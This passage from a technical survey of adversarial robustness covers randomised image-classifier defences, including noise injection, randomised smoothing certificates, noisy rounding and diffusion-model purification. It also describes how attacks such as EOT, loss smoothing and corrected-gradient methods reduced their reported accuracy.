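A designer can add noise to the image, to the activations of the inner layers or to the weights, and the same amount of noise has very different effects in each place. The linear dog-and-cat classifier used earlier multiplies 3,072 pixel values by weights of +0.05 or −0.05 and adds up the results. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 on every pixel value typically changes the total by about 0.55. If every pixel value is 0.5, noise on the weights has the same effect with a standard deviation of only 0.02. This is because the classifier multiplies each error in a weight by 0.5 but each error in a pixel by only 0.05.

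The designer must also choose whether to add noise only at test time or during training as well. Test-time noise works with any finished network, but the network hasn't been trained to handle it. Dziedzic and Krishnan tested both options on a CIFAR-10 network with noisy weights. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 hardly affected accuracy on clean images but gave no protection. At 0.02, test-time noise overwhelmed the weights, and the network did no better than guessing. Training with the noise restored its accuracy. A network trained with noise of 0.07 was more robust, though less accurate on clean images. Dziedzic and Krishnan put the limit for test-time noise at roughly the standard deviation of the values it is added to.

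### Random Self-Ensemble

In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017) add noise before every convolution layer, which scans an image for local patterns. They named the defence Random Self-Ensemble (RSE), but Dziedzic and Krishnan call it RobustNet. For a CIFAR-10 network with pixel values between 0 and 1, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 in the image and 0.1 before each later convolution layer.

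At every training step, the defender draws fresh noise for all these layers, runs some images through the noisy network and updates the weights by ordinary gradient descent. To classify an image, the defender runs it through the network several times with new noise each time, adds up the softmax probabilities and picks the class with the largest total. Each draw gives a slightly different network, so the defender gets the effect of many networks while storing only one. Liu and colleagues used 50 runs, although about ten were enough for good accuracy on clean images.

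The defence needs noise in both training and testing. When Liu and colleagues added noise to an ordinary network only at test time, its accuracy was about 20% without any attack. When they trained with noise but left it out at test time, accuracy under weak attacks fell.

They also explain why training on single noisy runs prepares the network for combining many. Suppose the true class gets a probability of 90% in one run and 30% in another. The average cross-entropy loss is 0.65, but the loss of the averaged probability, 60%, is only 0.51. The combined prediction's loss is never larger than the average loss of the single runs, so training to reduce that average lowers an upper limit on the combined prediction's loss.

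Training with noise also changes what the network learns. For small noise with standard deviation σ:

average loss with noise ≈ loss without noise + (σ²/2) · (sum of the second derivatives)

The first derivatives drop out because the noise averages to zero. For a linear classifier that gives the true class probability p, the extra term is (σ²/2) · p(1 − p) · ‖w‖². Training therefore favours smaller weights w, so an attacker gains less by changing each pixel. However, the extra term almost vanishes when the classifier is very confident. Liu and colleagues describe the effect as a limit on the Lipschitz constant, like the penalty of Lin and colleagues. But the derivation by Liu and colleagues assumes that the loss is convex, which is not generally true of deep networks.

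The test of RSE used an untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack that took the noise into account. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at several values of c, the constant that weights fooling the classifier against keeping the change to the image small.

| Defence | c = 0.01 | c = 0.03 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 9% | 4% | 2% |
| Adversarial training with FGSM | 27% | 10% | 4% | 1% |
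| Defensive distillation | 50% | 18% | 3% | 1% |
| Bounded activations, noisy training images | 75% | 48% | 21% | 14% |
| RSE | 90% | 86% | 67% | 35% |

RSE beats every other defence in the table by a wide margin, but the others are weak. Adversarial training with FGSM did no better than no defence. Liu and colleagues also compared RSE with adversarial training with PGD, which was slightly more robust than RSE but took about ten times as long to train.

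A fixed c is also a poor measure of attack strength, because the attack changes images by different amounts on different networks. When c is too small for a network, the attack barely changes the image, which may partly explain the 90% at c = 0.01. It is fairer to compare results at the same average L2 change. At 0.21, the attack succeeded on over 99% of images without a defence and on about 20% with RSE. This is a real improvement against this attack, but 0.21 is less than half the common L2 budget of 0.5.

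In a targeted test on one picture of a ship, the attack generally had to change the image much more to beat RSE than to beat the undefended network. But for two of the nine target classes, defensive distillation required an even larger change than RSE did, and Carlini and Wagner had already broken defensive distillation.

### Parametric Noise Injection

Choosing the right amount of noise for every layer by hand is slow. Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, made it part of training. Their defence (PNI) usually disturbs the weights. If v is one weight of a layer, the network uses:

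ṽ = v + α · η

Here η is Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation as the layer's weights, and α is a learned number that scales the noise. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.05 and α is 0.2, the scaled noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. In the default version, all the weights in a layer share one α. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) also covers versions with a separate α for each channel or each value, and versions that add noise to layer outputs.

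Gradient descent adjusts α along with the weights. Since the noise mostly makes classification harder, training could shrink α to zero. PNI therefore includes adversarial training, and its loss gives equal weight to clean images and PGD images. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022) write in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* that PNI and several similar defences also include a training mechanism to keep the noise from disappearing. When Dziedzic and Krishnan tried to learn RSE's noise levels in a similar way, the noise usually became too small and the network much less robust.

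Rakin and colleagues report that PNI improves robustness against FGSM, PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack, transfer attacks and ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs. But PNI includes adversarial training, which provides a lot of robustness without any noise, so it should be compared with adversarial training alone. In Dziedzic and Krishnan's tests against the Carlini-Wagner attack, PNI was about as robust as adversarial training alone at most distances and slightly more robust at large ones.

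### Inner layers or weights?

Dziedzic and Krishnan found that adding noise to the image and inner layers protects a network much better than adding it to the weights. They explain that a network has about ten times as many values in its image and activations as it has weights, and that those values vary about ten times as much, so a designer can add far more noise to them before the network stops working.

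A network with noise only in the image, or only in the inner layers, was less robust than one with noise before every convolution layer. The type of noise made no difference, which was also the case when noise was added to finished classifiers.

Under PGD, RSE alone did worse than adversarial training and PNI, both of which use PGD images in training. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, RSE did better than adversarial training. Combining RSE with adversarial training gave the most robust model in most of the tests on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The tests included PGD runs of up to 1,000 steps and used EOT, which averages gradients over the random draws.

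EOT, which averages gradients over random draws of the noise, reduced RSE's accuracy by about 10% compared with ordinary PGD when it used ten draws per step. Further draws added less and less, as expected, because the random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of draws. Ten draws reduce it to about a third and 100 draws to a tenth. Once the average is accurate, more draws can't help. Either the remaining images are robust, or even an accurate gradient points in the wrong direction. Dziedzic and Krishnan suspected the second, concluding that EOT did not recover fully useful gradients.

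Dziedzic and Krishnan also tried the Boundary attack, which needs no gradients. It starts from a heavily altered image with the wrong label and moves it towards the original in small random steps, keeping only those that preserve the wrong label. Against RSE, only about 20% of the starting images kept their wrong label when the attack used them. Dziedzic and Krishnan repeated the start until all of the images were misclassified and ran 25,000 steps, but the attack still failed. Near the boundary, the answer to each query depends on the noise, so the attack can't reliably identify which steps to keep. Testing each step many times would help, but would take many times more queries. The failure of this attack is therefore weak evidence that RSE is robust.

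### Smoothing the loss

Eustratiadis and colleagues plotted how the loss changes around an image for several randomised defences and found a surface full of small bumps. EOT misses this shape because it measures the average gradient at only one point, which may lie on the side of a bump, and not the slope a little further away.

Suppose, in an invented example with one pixel, that the averaged loss at pixel value x is x + 0.05 · sin(100x). The loss rises overall, so the attacker should raise the pixel. But its slope is 1 + 5 · cos(100x), which ranges from −4 to 6 and is negative at about 44% of points. More EOT draws can't correct this, because the sine term is part of the averaged loss. If the attacker instead averages the slope over nearby points, using Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, the sine term's effect almost cancels and the slope stays between about 0.94 and 1.06.

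Their attack does both kinds of averaging before every PGD step:

g = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∇ₓ L(fⱼ, x + ηᵢ, y)

The attacker picks m random points x + ηᵢ around the current image and computes the gradient at each for n draws fⱼ of the noisy network. With m = n = 16, each step takes 256 gradient computations. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. Three of the other defences also inject noise. Learn2Perturb learns more detailed noise levels than PNI, SE-SNN adds noise only to the second-to-last layer, and WCA, an earlier defence by the same group, uses correlated noise. k-Winners-Take-All uses no randomness.

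| Defence | PGD, 10 steps | With smoothing | PGD, 100 steps | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNI | 49.4% | 34.8% | 31.4% | 13.7% |
| Learn2Perturb | 56.1% | 47.2% | 20.5% | 18.2% |
| SE-SNN | 39.8% | 21.3% | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| WCA | 61.7% | 53.3% | 58.6% | 37.6% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 58.0% | 33.1% | 48.2% | 30.7% |

PNI appeared more robust than it was partly because the attack stopped too early. Increasing the attack from 10 to 100 steps without smoothing reduced PNI's accuracy by 18 percentage points, and adding smoothing reduced it by nearly 18 more. The final accuracy of 13.7% is far below the 40% or more that adversarial training alone usually keeps at a budget of 8/255, although the networks and attacks differ.

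The remaining accuracies are only upper bounds. The smoothed attack left k-Winners-Take-All at 30.7% accuracy, but Tramèr and colleagues had reduced it to almost zero by averaging over 20,000 points per step. More averaging might also lower WCA's 37.6%.

Eustratiadis and colleagues also tested the two kinds of averaging separately. Ten steps of PGD left PNI with 50.6% accuracy. Averaging over 16 EOT draws reduced this to 49.1%, averaging over 16 nearby points reduced it to 48.7%, and doing both reduced it to 34.8%. They conclude that the two methods complement each other. But the combined attack used 256 gradients per step, while each separate attack used only 16, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation. Testing EOT with 256 draws would have been a better comparison, though the diminishing returns that Dziedzic and Krishnan found suggest it would not have reduced accuracy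 to 34.8%.

ZOO also worked better with smoothing, lowering PNI's accuracy to 54.3% instead of 62.1%. The gradient attack lowered it to 13.7%, so a tester who relied on ZOO would have greatly overestimated the defence's robustness.

### Repeated attempts

Randomness can even help an attacker who is allowed to try again. If the classifier misreads an image in a share q of independent draws, the chance of at least one error in k attempts is:

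1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q = 10% and ten attempts, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

| Misread per draw | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 30% | 97% | over 99.9% |

Random noise can help an attacker who needs to get one forbidden picture past a filter, because the filter may accept the picture on one of many attempts. A filter without randomness that recognises the picture would reject it every time. The defender could make the noise depend on the image, so that the same picture always gets the same noise, but the attacker could then get new noise by changing one pixel by a single step. Limiting the number of attempts works better, if the defender can tell which attempts come from the same attacker.

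Voting also reduces the risk. If the classifier misclassifies an image in 10% of draws, a majority vote over 11 draws is wrong only about 0.03% of the time, and the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 0.3%. But voting favours whichever label is more common. With two classes, if the attacker raises the error rate per draw to 60%, the same vote is wrong 75% of the time. Liu and colleagues saw this reversal in RSE. Under weak attacks, combining 50 runs was about 8 percentage points more accurate than using a single run, but once the average L2 change exceeded 0.93, the single run was more accurate. For this reason, Dziedzic and Krishnan argue that combining runs is the wrong way to make a network robust.

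Randomness also makes results easy to misread. Suppose a classifier mislabels a clean image in 5% of random draws. A tester restarts an attack ten times, classifies each result once, and counts the image as broken if any of the ten labels is wrong. Even an attack that did nothing would appear to break about 40% of such images. This count is fair for a system that uses a single draw and allows ten attempts, but not for one that averages many draws.

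*Stochastic Security* (2020) proposes a defence that cleans images with many small random steps. It argues that testers should judge a randomised defence by its average prediction, and that an attacker should claim success only after enough random draws to estimate that average well. According to the paper, earlier studies typically used about 10 to 30 draws. If an image's true class wins 55% of draws against one other class, it will still lose a 20-draw vote about a quarter of the time. Testers therefore need to check a finished adversarial image on fresh draws, using as many as the real system would.

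### A guarantee from averaging

According to Tramèr and colleagues, randomness rarely helps a defence unless it is used in a principled way. Randomised smoothing does use it in a principled way. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with an ordinary network and returns the most common label. Cao and Gong's region-based vote works similarly with uniform noise, but high-confidence attacks beat it because it had no proof of how large a change to the image its labels would withstand.

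Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave such a proof in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Let p be the probability that the network labels a noisy copy of image x as a dog, and suppose p is more than one half. The attacker adds a change δ of L2 length d to the image, which shifts every noisy copy by δ. The proof gives a lower bound on p after this shift.

The network gives the label dog to some region of the space of all images, and that region contains a share p of the cloud around x. The proof assumes the worst possible region with that share. For any point z, the ratio between its density in the moved cloud and in the original one is:

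exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − d²/2σ² )

This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of the attack. To lose as much as possible when the cloud moves, the dog region must contain the points where the ratio is smallest, which are those furthest back in that direction. The worst region is therefore everything behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ. To contain a share p of the original cloud, this boundary must lie at a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p) in front of x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. After the attack, the boundary is closer by d, and the share falls to:

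p′ = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ )

As long as p′ stays above one half, dog wins the vote. This holds for every change shorter than the certified radius:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 0.58. No attack can change the vote within that distance, with or without good gradients. This holds for any network, because the proof assumes the worst case. The formula gives a guaranteed minimum distance for the vote, whereas Ford and colleagues used it to estimate how far an image is from an ordinary network's nearest error.

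| Share of noisy copies with the winning label | Radius at σ = 0.25 | Radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.58 | 1.16 |
| 99.9% | 0.77 | 1.55 |

Doubling the noise doubles the radius only if p stays the same. In practice, stronger noise hides more of the image, so p falls and the vote gets more clean images wrong.

The guarantee also takes a lot of computation, because the defender has to estimate p by classifying many noisy copies. If all n copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% sure that p is at least 0.001^(1/n). Showing that p is at least 0.99 therefore takes 688 copies with the same label. At σ = 0.25, 100,000 such copies give a radius of 0.95, and a radius of 1.25 would take about 24 million.

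The guarantee is much weaker for L-infinity budgets. On CIFAR-10, changing every value by 8/255 produces a change with an L2 length of 1.74, three times the radius of 0.58. That radius covers all L-infinity changes only up to about 2.7/255. The gap grows with image size, because changing more values by the same amount increases the L2 length.

Some systems return the label from a single noisy run instead of a vote. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, give a bound for these. An attack of length d can raise the expected error rate by at most:

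2Φ( d/2σ ) − 1

At d = 0.5, this is 68 percentage points for σ = 0.25 and 38 for σ = 0.5. With their best-known deep networks for CIFAR-10, they report over 82% accuracy on clean images and a guaranteed 45% against L2 attacks of length 0.5. Their theory puts pixel values between −1 and 1. If the attack length uses that scale too, it equals only 0.25 on the usual 0-to-1 scale.

Dziedzic and Krishnan wrote in 2020 that the best provable results at the time came from combining randomised smoothing with adversarial training.

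### Certifiably wrong labels

The proof does not use the true label. If the classifier labels 99% of an image's noisy copies "cat", the vote is "cat" for every image within a distance of 0.58 of the original, even if the original shows a dog.

Suppose an attacker changes a photograph of a dog by an L2 distance of 0.9 and reaches an image whose noisy copies are labelled cat 99% of the time. This image has a certified radius of 0.58 for the wrong label. The original photograph's certificate is still valid, but its radius is at most 0.32 because the two certified regions can't overlap. A high-confidence attack that averages over the noise is designed to find such stable mistakes. The network may also consistently misclassify noisy copies of an unaltered image, in which case the wrong label is certified without any attack.

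A defender therefore can't use a certificate to check whether a newly submitted picture has the right label. Certificates are useful for evaluation, where the tester knows the true labels and can count the test images that are both correctly classified and certified at a given radius. Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, describe an attack by Ghiasi and colleagues that makes changes larger than the certified radius but hard for people to see, and gets the classifier to certify the wrong label. The theorem still holds, because the altered image lies outside the region that the original certificate covers.

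### Noise followed by rounding

Rounding pixel values removes small changes, except when a value is close enough to a cutoff for an attacker to push it across. *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization* (Zhang and Liang, 2019) adds noise before rounding, so that the attacker can't be sure which side of the cutoff such a value will end up on. The defence picks a few colours from noisy samples of the image's pixels, adds Gaussian noise to every pixel and replaces each one with the nearest of those colours. An ordinary network then classifies the result without being retrained.

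They also prove a guarantee, based on how hard it is to tell the processed versions of the original and altered images apart. Their measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two random outputs have identical distributions and grows as they become easier to distinguish. For Gaussian noise alone, an image with N values and an L-infinity budget of ε:

KL ≤ Nε² / 2σ²

Repeated runs provably favour the correct label if the KL divergence is less than half the square of that label's lead, which is its probability minus that of the most likely wrong label. The lead can't exceed 1, so this guarantee requires a divergence below 0.5.

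Rounding cannot increase the divergence. A pixel close to one of the chosen colours usually becomes that colour whether or not the attacker has changed it, so it contributes almost nothing to the divergence. On ImageNet, rounding reduced the bound to about a third of its value for noise alone.

Even that bound is far too large at the usual budgets. For a 299 × 299 colour image, which has 268,203 values, the bound for noise alone is about 131 with noise of 32 and a budget of 1, both on the scale from 0 to 255. Getting it below 0.5 requires a budget of about 0.06, or about 0.1 with rounding. Zhang and Liang likewise found that their ImageNet guarantee was useful only for budgets below 0.1, whereas the usual budget is 8.

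Their attacks gave much higher figures. They ran ten PGD steps, averaged 100 gradients per step and replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation, as in BPDA. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images, with perturbation budgets on a 0 to 255 scale.

| Defence | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| 2-bit rounding | 20.4% | 8.7% | 3.4% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30.7% | 9.8% | 2.3% |
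| Gaussian noise | 57.3% | 29.9% | 11.4% |
| Noise and rounding | 56.0% | 46.0% | 29.4% |

Adding rounding to the noise doesn't help at the smallest attack budget but helps considerably at the larger ones. Using eight fixed colours instead of colours from the image reduced the accuracy of a smooth version of the defence from about 30% to 16% at a budget of 4.

Aiming for high confidence didn't defeat the defence. With a Carlini-Wagner loss at κ = 50, the smooth version kept 26.4% accuracy at a budget of 4, close to the 28.3% under cross-entropy. But both attacks ran for only ten steps, and the same attack with cross-entropy left even an undefended model with 2.3% accuracy. A longer attack, or one that also smooths the loss, might lower all these figures. Zhang and Liang found that averaging more gradients made the attack stronger, though with diminishing returns.

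Rounding alone already works well on MNIST. Adding noise and rounding to two levels kept 94.4% accuracy there at a budget of 0.1, compared with 12.0% for the undefended network. When Zhang and Liang added the defence to an adversarially trained MNIST network, the network became less robust.

Sharad and colleagues tested a simpler, related defence that adds uniform noise of up to δ to each pixel value and then rounds to a fixed number of bits. Against 11 attacks that didn't take the defence into account, adding noise with δ = 0.05 before 5-bit rounding raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 21% to 49%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 95% to 85%. On ImageNet, noise with δ = 0.1 gave 67.8% accuracy under attack alone and 68.0% with 5-bit rounding, so the rounding contributed almost nothing. Rounding to 5 bits leaves 32 levels per channel, which changes the image far less than Zhang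 and Liang's reduction to a handful of colours.

They then attacked the defence with BPDA and EOT together, choosing a random wrong label for each of 100 ImageNet images. Without noise, the attack reached an average probability of 80% for the chosen label in fewer than 20 steps. It took about 45 steps to reach 60% with noise of up to 0.1, and about 140 steps with noise of up to 0.2. High-confidence images also required larger changes, with a normalised L2 distance of over 0.035 at the higher noise level, compared with less than 0.02 without noise.

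The attack still defeated the defence, as well as region-based classification and random cropping. Sharad and colleagues suggest that the extra effort the attack requires might be enough protection where attackers have little time or can make only very small changes. A time limit offers little security if the attacker can prepare the image in advance. Limiting the size of the change is more meaningful, but their test set no fixed limit, so it doesn't show how many images the defence would protect under one.

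## Do defences that clean the image with generative models survive?

Strong noise masks an attacker's changes, but it also obscures the picture. A defender could avoid this trade-off by adding noise and then removing it without restoring the attacker's changes. Researchers have tried this with diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, which learn to turn noise into realistic pictures. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, two earlier defences that cleaned images with generative models, had largely failed, but diffusion models produce far more realistic images.

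### Adding noise and removing it

Nie and colleagues introduced the best-known diffusion purifier, DiffPure, in 2022. It first reduces the contrast of the image x slightly and adds Gaussian noise η:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · η

ᾱₜ falls from 1 towards 0 as the defender adds more noise. At ᾱₜ = 0.9, each pixel value shrinks to 95% of its original size and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to the range −1 to 1, where a budget of 8/255 becomes about 0.063. The noise's standard deviation is then about five times the largest change the attacker can make to a pixel.

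A network removes the noise in many small steps:

xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · [ xₜ − (1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · η̂(xₜ, t) ] + σₜz

Here η̂ is the network's estimate of the noise in the current image, and ᾱₜ is the product of the α values up to step t. Each step subtracts a small part of the estimated noise, restores some contrast and adds a little fresh noise z, scaled by σₜ. After up to about 100 steps, an ordinary classifier labels the result.

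Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and adversarial images converge as the noise increases. However, *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) points out that this doesn't guarantee that the purified image keeps the original's class. With too much noise, the network may turn a dog into a convincing cat. DiffPure therefore limits the noise so that the main content of the image stays visible, but this may leave part of the attack in place. *ADBM* (2024) found that adding more noise steadily raised DiffPure's robustness and lowered its accuracy on clean images.

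### Why purifiers are hard to attack

To attack a purifier directly, an attacker needs a gradient through every denoising step. The gradient may vanish or explode, and storing all the intermediate results takes more memory than most graphics processors have. The purifier also draws new noise on each run, so the attacker has to average gradients over many runs with EOT.

Nguyen and colleagues found that DiffPure takes 4.13 seconds to purify one ImageNet picture on a fast graphics processor. At that speed, PGD with 100 steps and 20 draws per step would need over two hours per picture just to run the purifier forwards.

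These obstacles make adversarial images harder to find, but they don't reduce the number that exist. The memory problem has a standard solution called checkpointing. The attacker saves only the image after each denoising step, then works backwards and recomputes one step at a time. This takes extra computation but gives the exact gradient.

### From 70.64% to 17.19%

The original DiffPure paper used the adjoint method, which needs less memory and recovers the gradient by solving a second equation alongside the denoising process. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) explains that this method is accurate in theory but accumulates numerical errors in practice. AutoAttack with adjoint gradients left DiffPure with 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

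Attacks with better gradients soon lowered this figure. *DiffAttack* (2023) reduced it to 46.88% by adding a loss on the intermediate images. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, recommended plain PGD with EOT and full gradients, which gave 46.84%. *ADBM* used a similar attack and found 45.83%.

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) then found errors in the code researchers had used to compute exact gradients. In some programs, for example, rounding made the backward calculation use slightly different time steps from the forward one. Others used too few random draws. The table shows how DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 throughout.

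| Evaluation | Attack | Success criterion for the defence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | One purified copy correct | 70.64% |
| *DiffAttack* | Exact gradients, extra loss | One purified copy correct | 46.88% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT, full gradients | One purified copy correct | 46.84% |
| *ADBM* | PGD with EOT, full gradients | One purified copy correct | 45.83% |
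| Wang and colleagues | DiffHammer, 10 draws per step | Average over 10 copies | 42.54% |
| Wang and colleagues | DiffHammer, 10 draws per step | All 10 copies correct | 22.66% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients, 10 draws per step | Majority of 10 copies correct | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients, 10 draws per step | All 10 copies correct | 17.19% |

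Better gradients caused most of the first drop, from about 71% to 47%, and the later drop to 17% came largely from a stricter criterion. When Kassis and colleagues kept the old criterion and ran their corrected attack for only ten steps, they measured 48.05%, close to Lee and Kim's result. The later evaluations used fewer images than a full test, 512 for DiffHammer and 256 for DiffBreak, so differences of a few points mean little.

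Requiring all ten copies to be correct makes sense if an attacker can submit the same image ten times and needs only one success. But purification sometimes changes the predicted label of a clean image too. Wang and colleagues found that single purified copies of clean images were classified correctly 91% of the time, but all ten copies were correct for only 77% of images, so the strict score is already down to 77% before any attack.

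The 17.19% is also too low for an attacker with only ten attempts. Kassis and colleagues checked ten new copies at every step of the attack and stopped at the first error. Over 100 steps, this gives the attack up to 1,000 chances, so random errors could break many images even if the attack had no effect. Checking ten new copies of only the finished image would be fairer. The majority-vote result of 39.45% is less affected by this problem and is a better guide to how a voting system would perform.

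### Why an identity stand-in fails

Attackers often use the simplest form of BPDA, which treats the purifier as if it returned the image unchanged. In Wang and colleagues' tests of DiffPure, this attack left an average accuracy of 70.74%, while PGD through the real purifier left 52.73%. Under the majority vote used by Kassis and colleagues, accuracy was 72.27% against this form of BPDA and 39.45% against an attack with exact gradients, so a designer who tested only with the former would have measured nearly twice the accuracy.

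The stand-in fails because purification does not return the image to something close to the original. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found that purifying attacked CIFAR-10 images increased their average L2 distance from the clean originals from 1.08 to 3.64. The L-infinity distance rose from 0.031 to 0.316, about ten times the attack budget. The purifier produces a new picture that usually shows the same object with many details changed.

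The purifier also weakens some changes much more than others. When Liu and Wei fixed the random draws and varied the input slightly, the spread of the purified images shrank from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24. Changes that make an image look less natural mostly disappeared, while changes from one natural-looking image to another largely survived. The identity stand-in gives the attacker no information about which changes will survive. Wang and colleagues' attack was weaker when they left out the purifier's gradient, and DiffPure's average accuracy rose by 27 percentage points.

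### Do the random draws need different attacks?

Even exact gradients can be hard to use if different random draws need different attacks. Suppose brightening one patch of a dog photograph fools the classifier on half of the random draws, and darkening the same patch fools it on the other half. The two gradients cancel, so an attacker who averages them leaves the patch unchanged and fools the classifier on none of the draws, even though changing the patch in either direction would fool it on half.

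DiffHammer is designed to make this choice. At each step, it draws ten purifications, estimates which of them a single change could fool together, and gives their gradients more weight. It combines the gradients at the purified images, then sends the result back through only one purification. Wang and colleagues report that this loses little accuracy and is roughly ten times faster than computing every gradient in full.

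Kassis and colleagues argue that the selection is unnecessary once the gradients are correct. In their tests, it lowered DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy by three images out of 256, and it weakened the attack on another diffusion purifier, GDMP. They dismiss its advantage under the all-ten criterion as random variation, but it lowered accuracy from 17.19% to 10.16%, or by 18 images. Selection may help an attacker who needs only one success, but there is little evidence that it helps against a majority vote.

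### What remains without the randomness

Liu and Wei separate the part of DiffPure's measured robustness that remains when the attacker knows the exact random draws from the part that depends on the attacker not knowing them. They cite a test in which accuracy fell to 16.8% when the attacker knew the draws. The gap between this and Lee and Kim's 46.84% suggests that about 30 percentage points depend on randomness, although the two evaluations differ in other ways.

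Liu and Wei found that the random draws caused about 170 times as much variance in the purified image as attack-sized changes to the input. They describe the extra robustness as gradient masking and report that EOT does not remove it.

That label is only partly justified. White-box attackers do not normally know the random draws, so 16.8% is not a robust accuracy in the usual sense. If an image within the budget would fool most draws and the attack misses it, the defence is masking its gradients. If no such image exists, fresh randomness does protect against a single attempt. The tests at 8/255 do not show how often each case occurs.

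Purification also has to improve on simpler defences to be useful. Wang and colleagues placed DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that keeps 60.0% accuracy on its own. The combination averaged only 51.75% under the most effective attack they tried, and the network classified all ten purified copies correctly for only about 35% of images.

### Smooth changes and missing gradients

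An attacker who is not restricted to a small change per pixel can lower accuracy much further. Kassis and colleagues designed an attack that spreads its changes smoothly over neighbouring pixels, because the purifier's noise disrupts fine patterns more easily than broad ones. They limited the change with LPIPS, which measures how different two images look by comparing their internal features in a neural network. With 128 draws per vote, DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on ImageNet.

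This result shows that DiffPure offers little protection against changes that are hard to see but fall outside the usual norm. It does not refute a claim about the 8/255 budget, because these images may exceed it. The same attack also left only 0.78% accuracy when DiffPure protected an adversarially trained network.

MimicDiffusion failed against attacks within the usual perturbation budget. This purifier starts from pure noise and uses the submitted image only to guide the denoising. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker must differentiate it again, which standard software does not do by default. The original attacks therefore had no meaningful gradient, and the paper reported 92.67% accuracy. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing gradient and measured 25.78% accuracy by majority vote at 8/255. The classifier was correct on all 128 purified copies for only 2.73% of images,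 though this is a much harder test than the ten-copy version.

### What newer purifiers claim

Several newer defences add even more randomness. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, replace all the noise at each denoising step instead of keeping some from the step before. Accuracy under PGD with EOT at 8/255 rose steadily with the share of new noise, and they claim an advantage of more than 20 percentage points over earlier purifiers. But accuracy would also be expected to rise if the noise only made the attack harder to compute. A test with fixed random draws would help distinguish this effect from real robustness.

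*NADD* increases the noise while keeping the purified image within a chosen range of distances from the submitted one. Nguyen and colleagues report 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, which they call a record for both purification and adversarial training. Their method needs only 29 denoising steps and about one second per image, which makes it easier for attackers to compute full gradients. They say it does not rely on obfuscated gradients, yet they suggest that extra noise helps by "deceiving white-box attacks". An attack deceived by noise may miss adversarial images. Earlier purifiers failed under AutoAttack with better gradients, which is a reason to wait for independent tests.

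In *AMRM-Pure*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a different kind of generative model, which hides patches of an image and reconstructs them from the rest. They found that adversarial changes disrupt the relationships the model detects between patches, so their defence adjusts the image to restore them. They claim the best results so far on four datasets under adaptive attacks.

*TARO* (2026) tests its purifier against the smooth attack from *DiffBreak*. Accuracy fell to 0.0% on CIFAR-10 for a version of DiffPure built on a newer diffusion model, while *TARO* reports substantially higher accuracy for its own method. But the test used only 64 images, repeated three times, and 20 draws per step. Kassis and colleagues used 128 draws on the same dataset, so the attack on *TARO* may have been weaker.

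Keeping the choice of purifier secret may not help much either. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, ran PGD with EOT through one public diffusion purifier and tried the resulting images on other purifiers in front of the same classifier. At an L-infinity budget of 4/255, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, even though the attacker had no access to the target purifier and so could not compute its gradients. The average covers simple filters and JPEG compression as well as diffusion purifiers, so it does not give the success rate against the strongest ones.

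### Realistic compression

Learned compression models offer a way to remove an attacker's changes with less computation. One network reduces the image to a compact code, and another reconstructs the image from that code. Designers can train the second network to reproduce the original closely, or to produce natural-looking images even if it invents some details. If compression loses the texture of a tree's leaves, for example, a model trained for realism fills in plausible new leaves.

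*Keep It Real* (2025) compares models with low and high realism on ImageNet. The table lists the accuracy of a ResNet50 classifier under the most effective attack on each model, with the low-realism result first.

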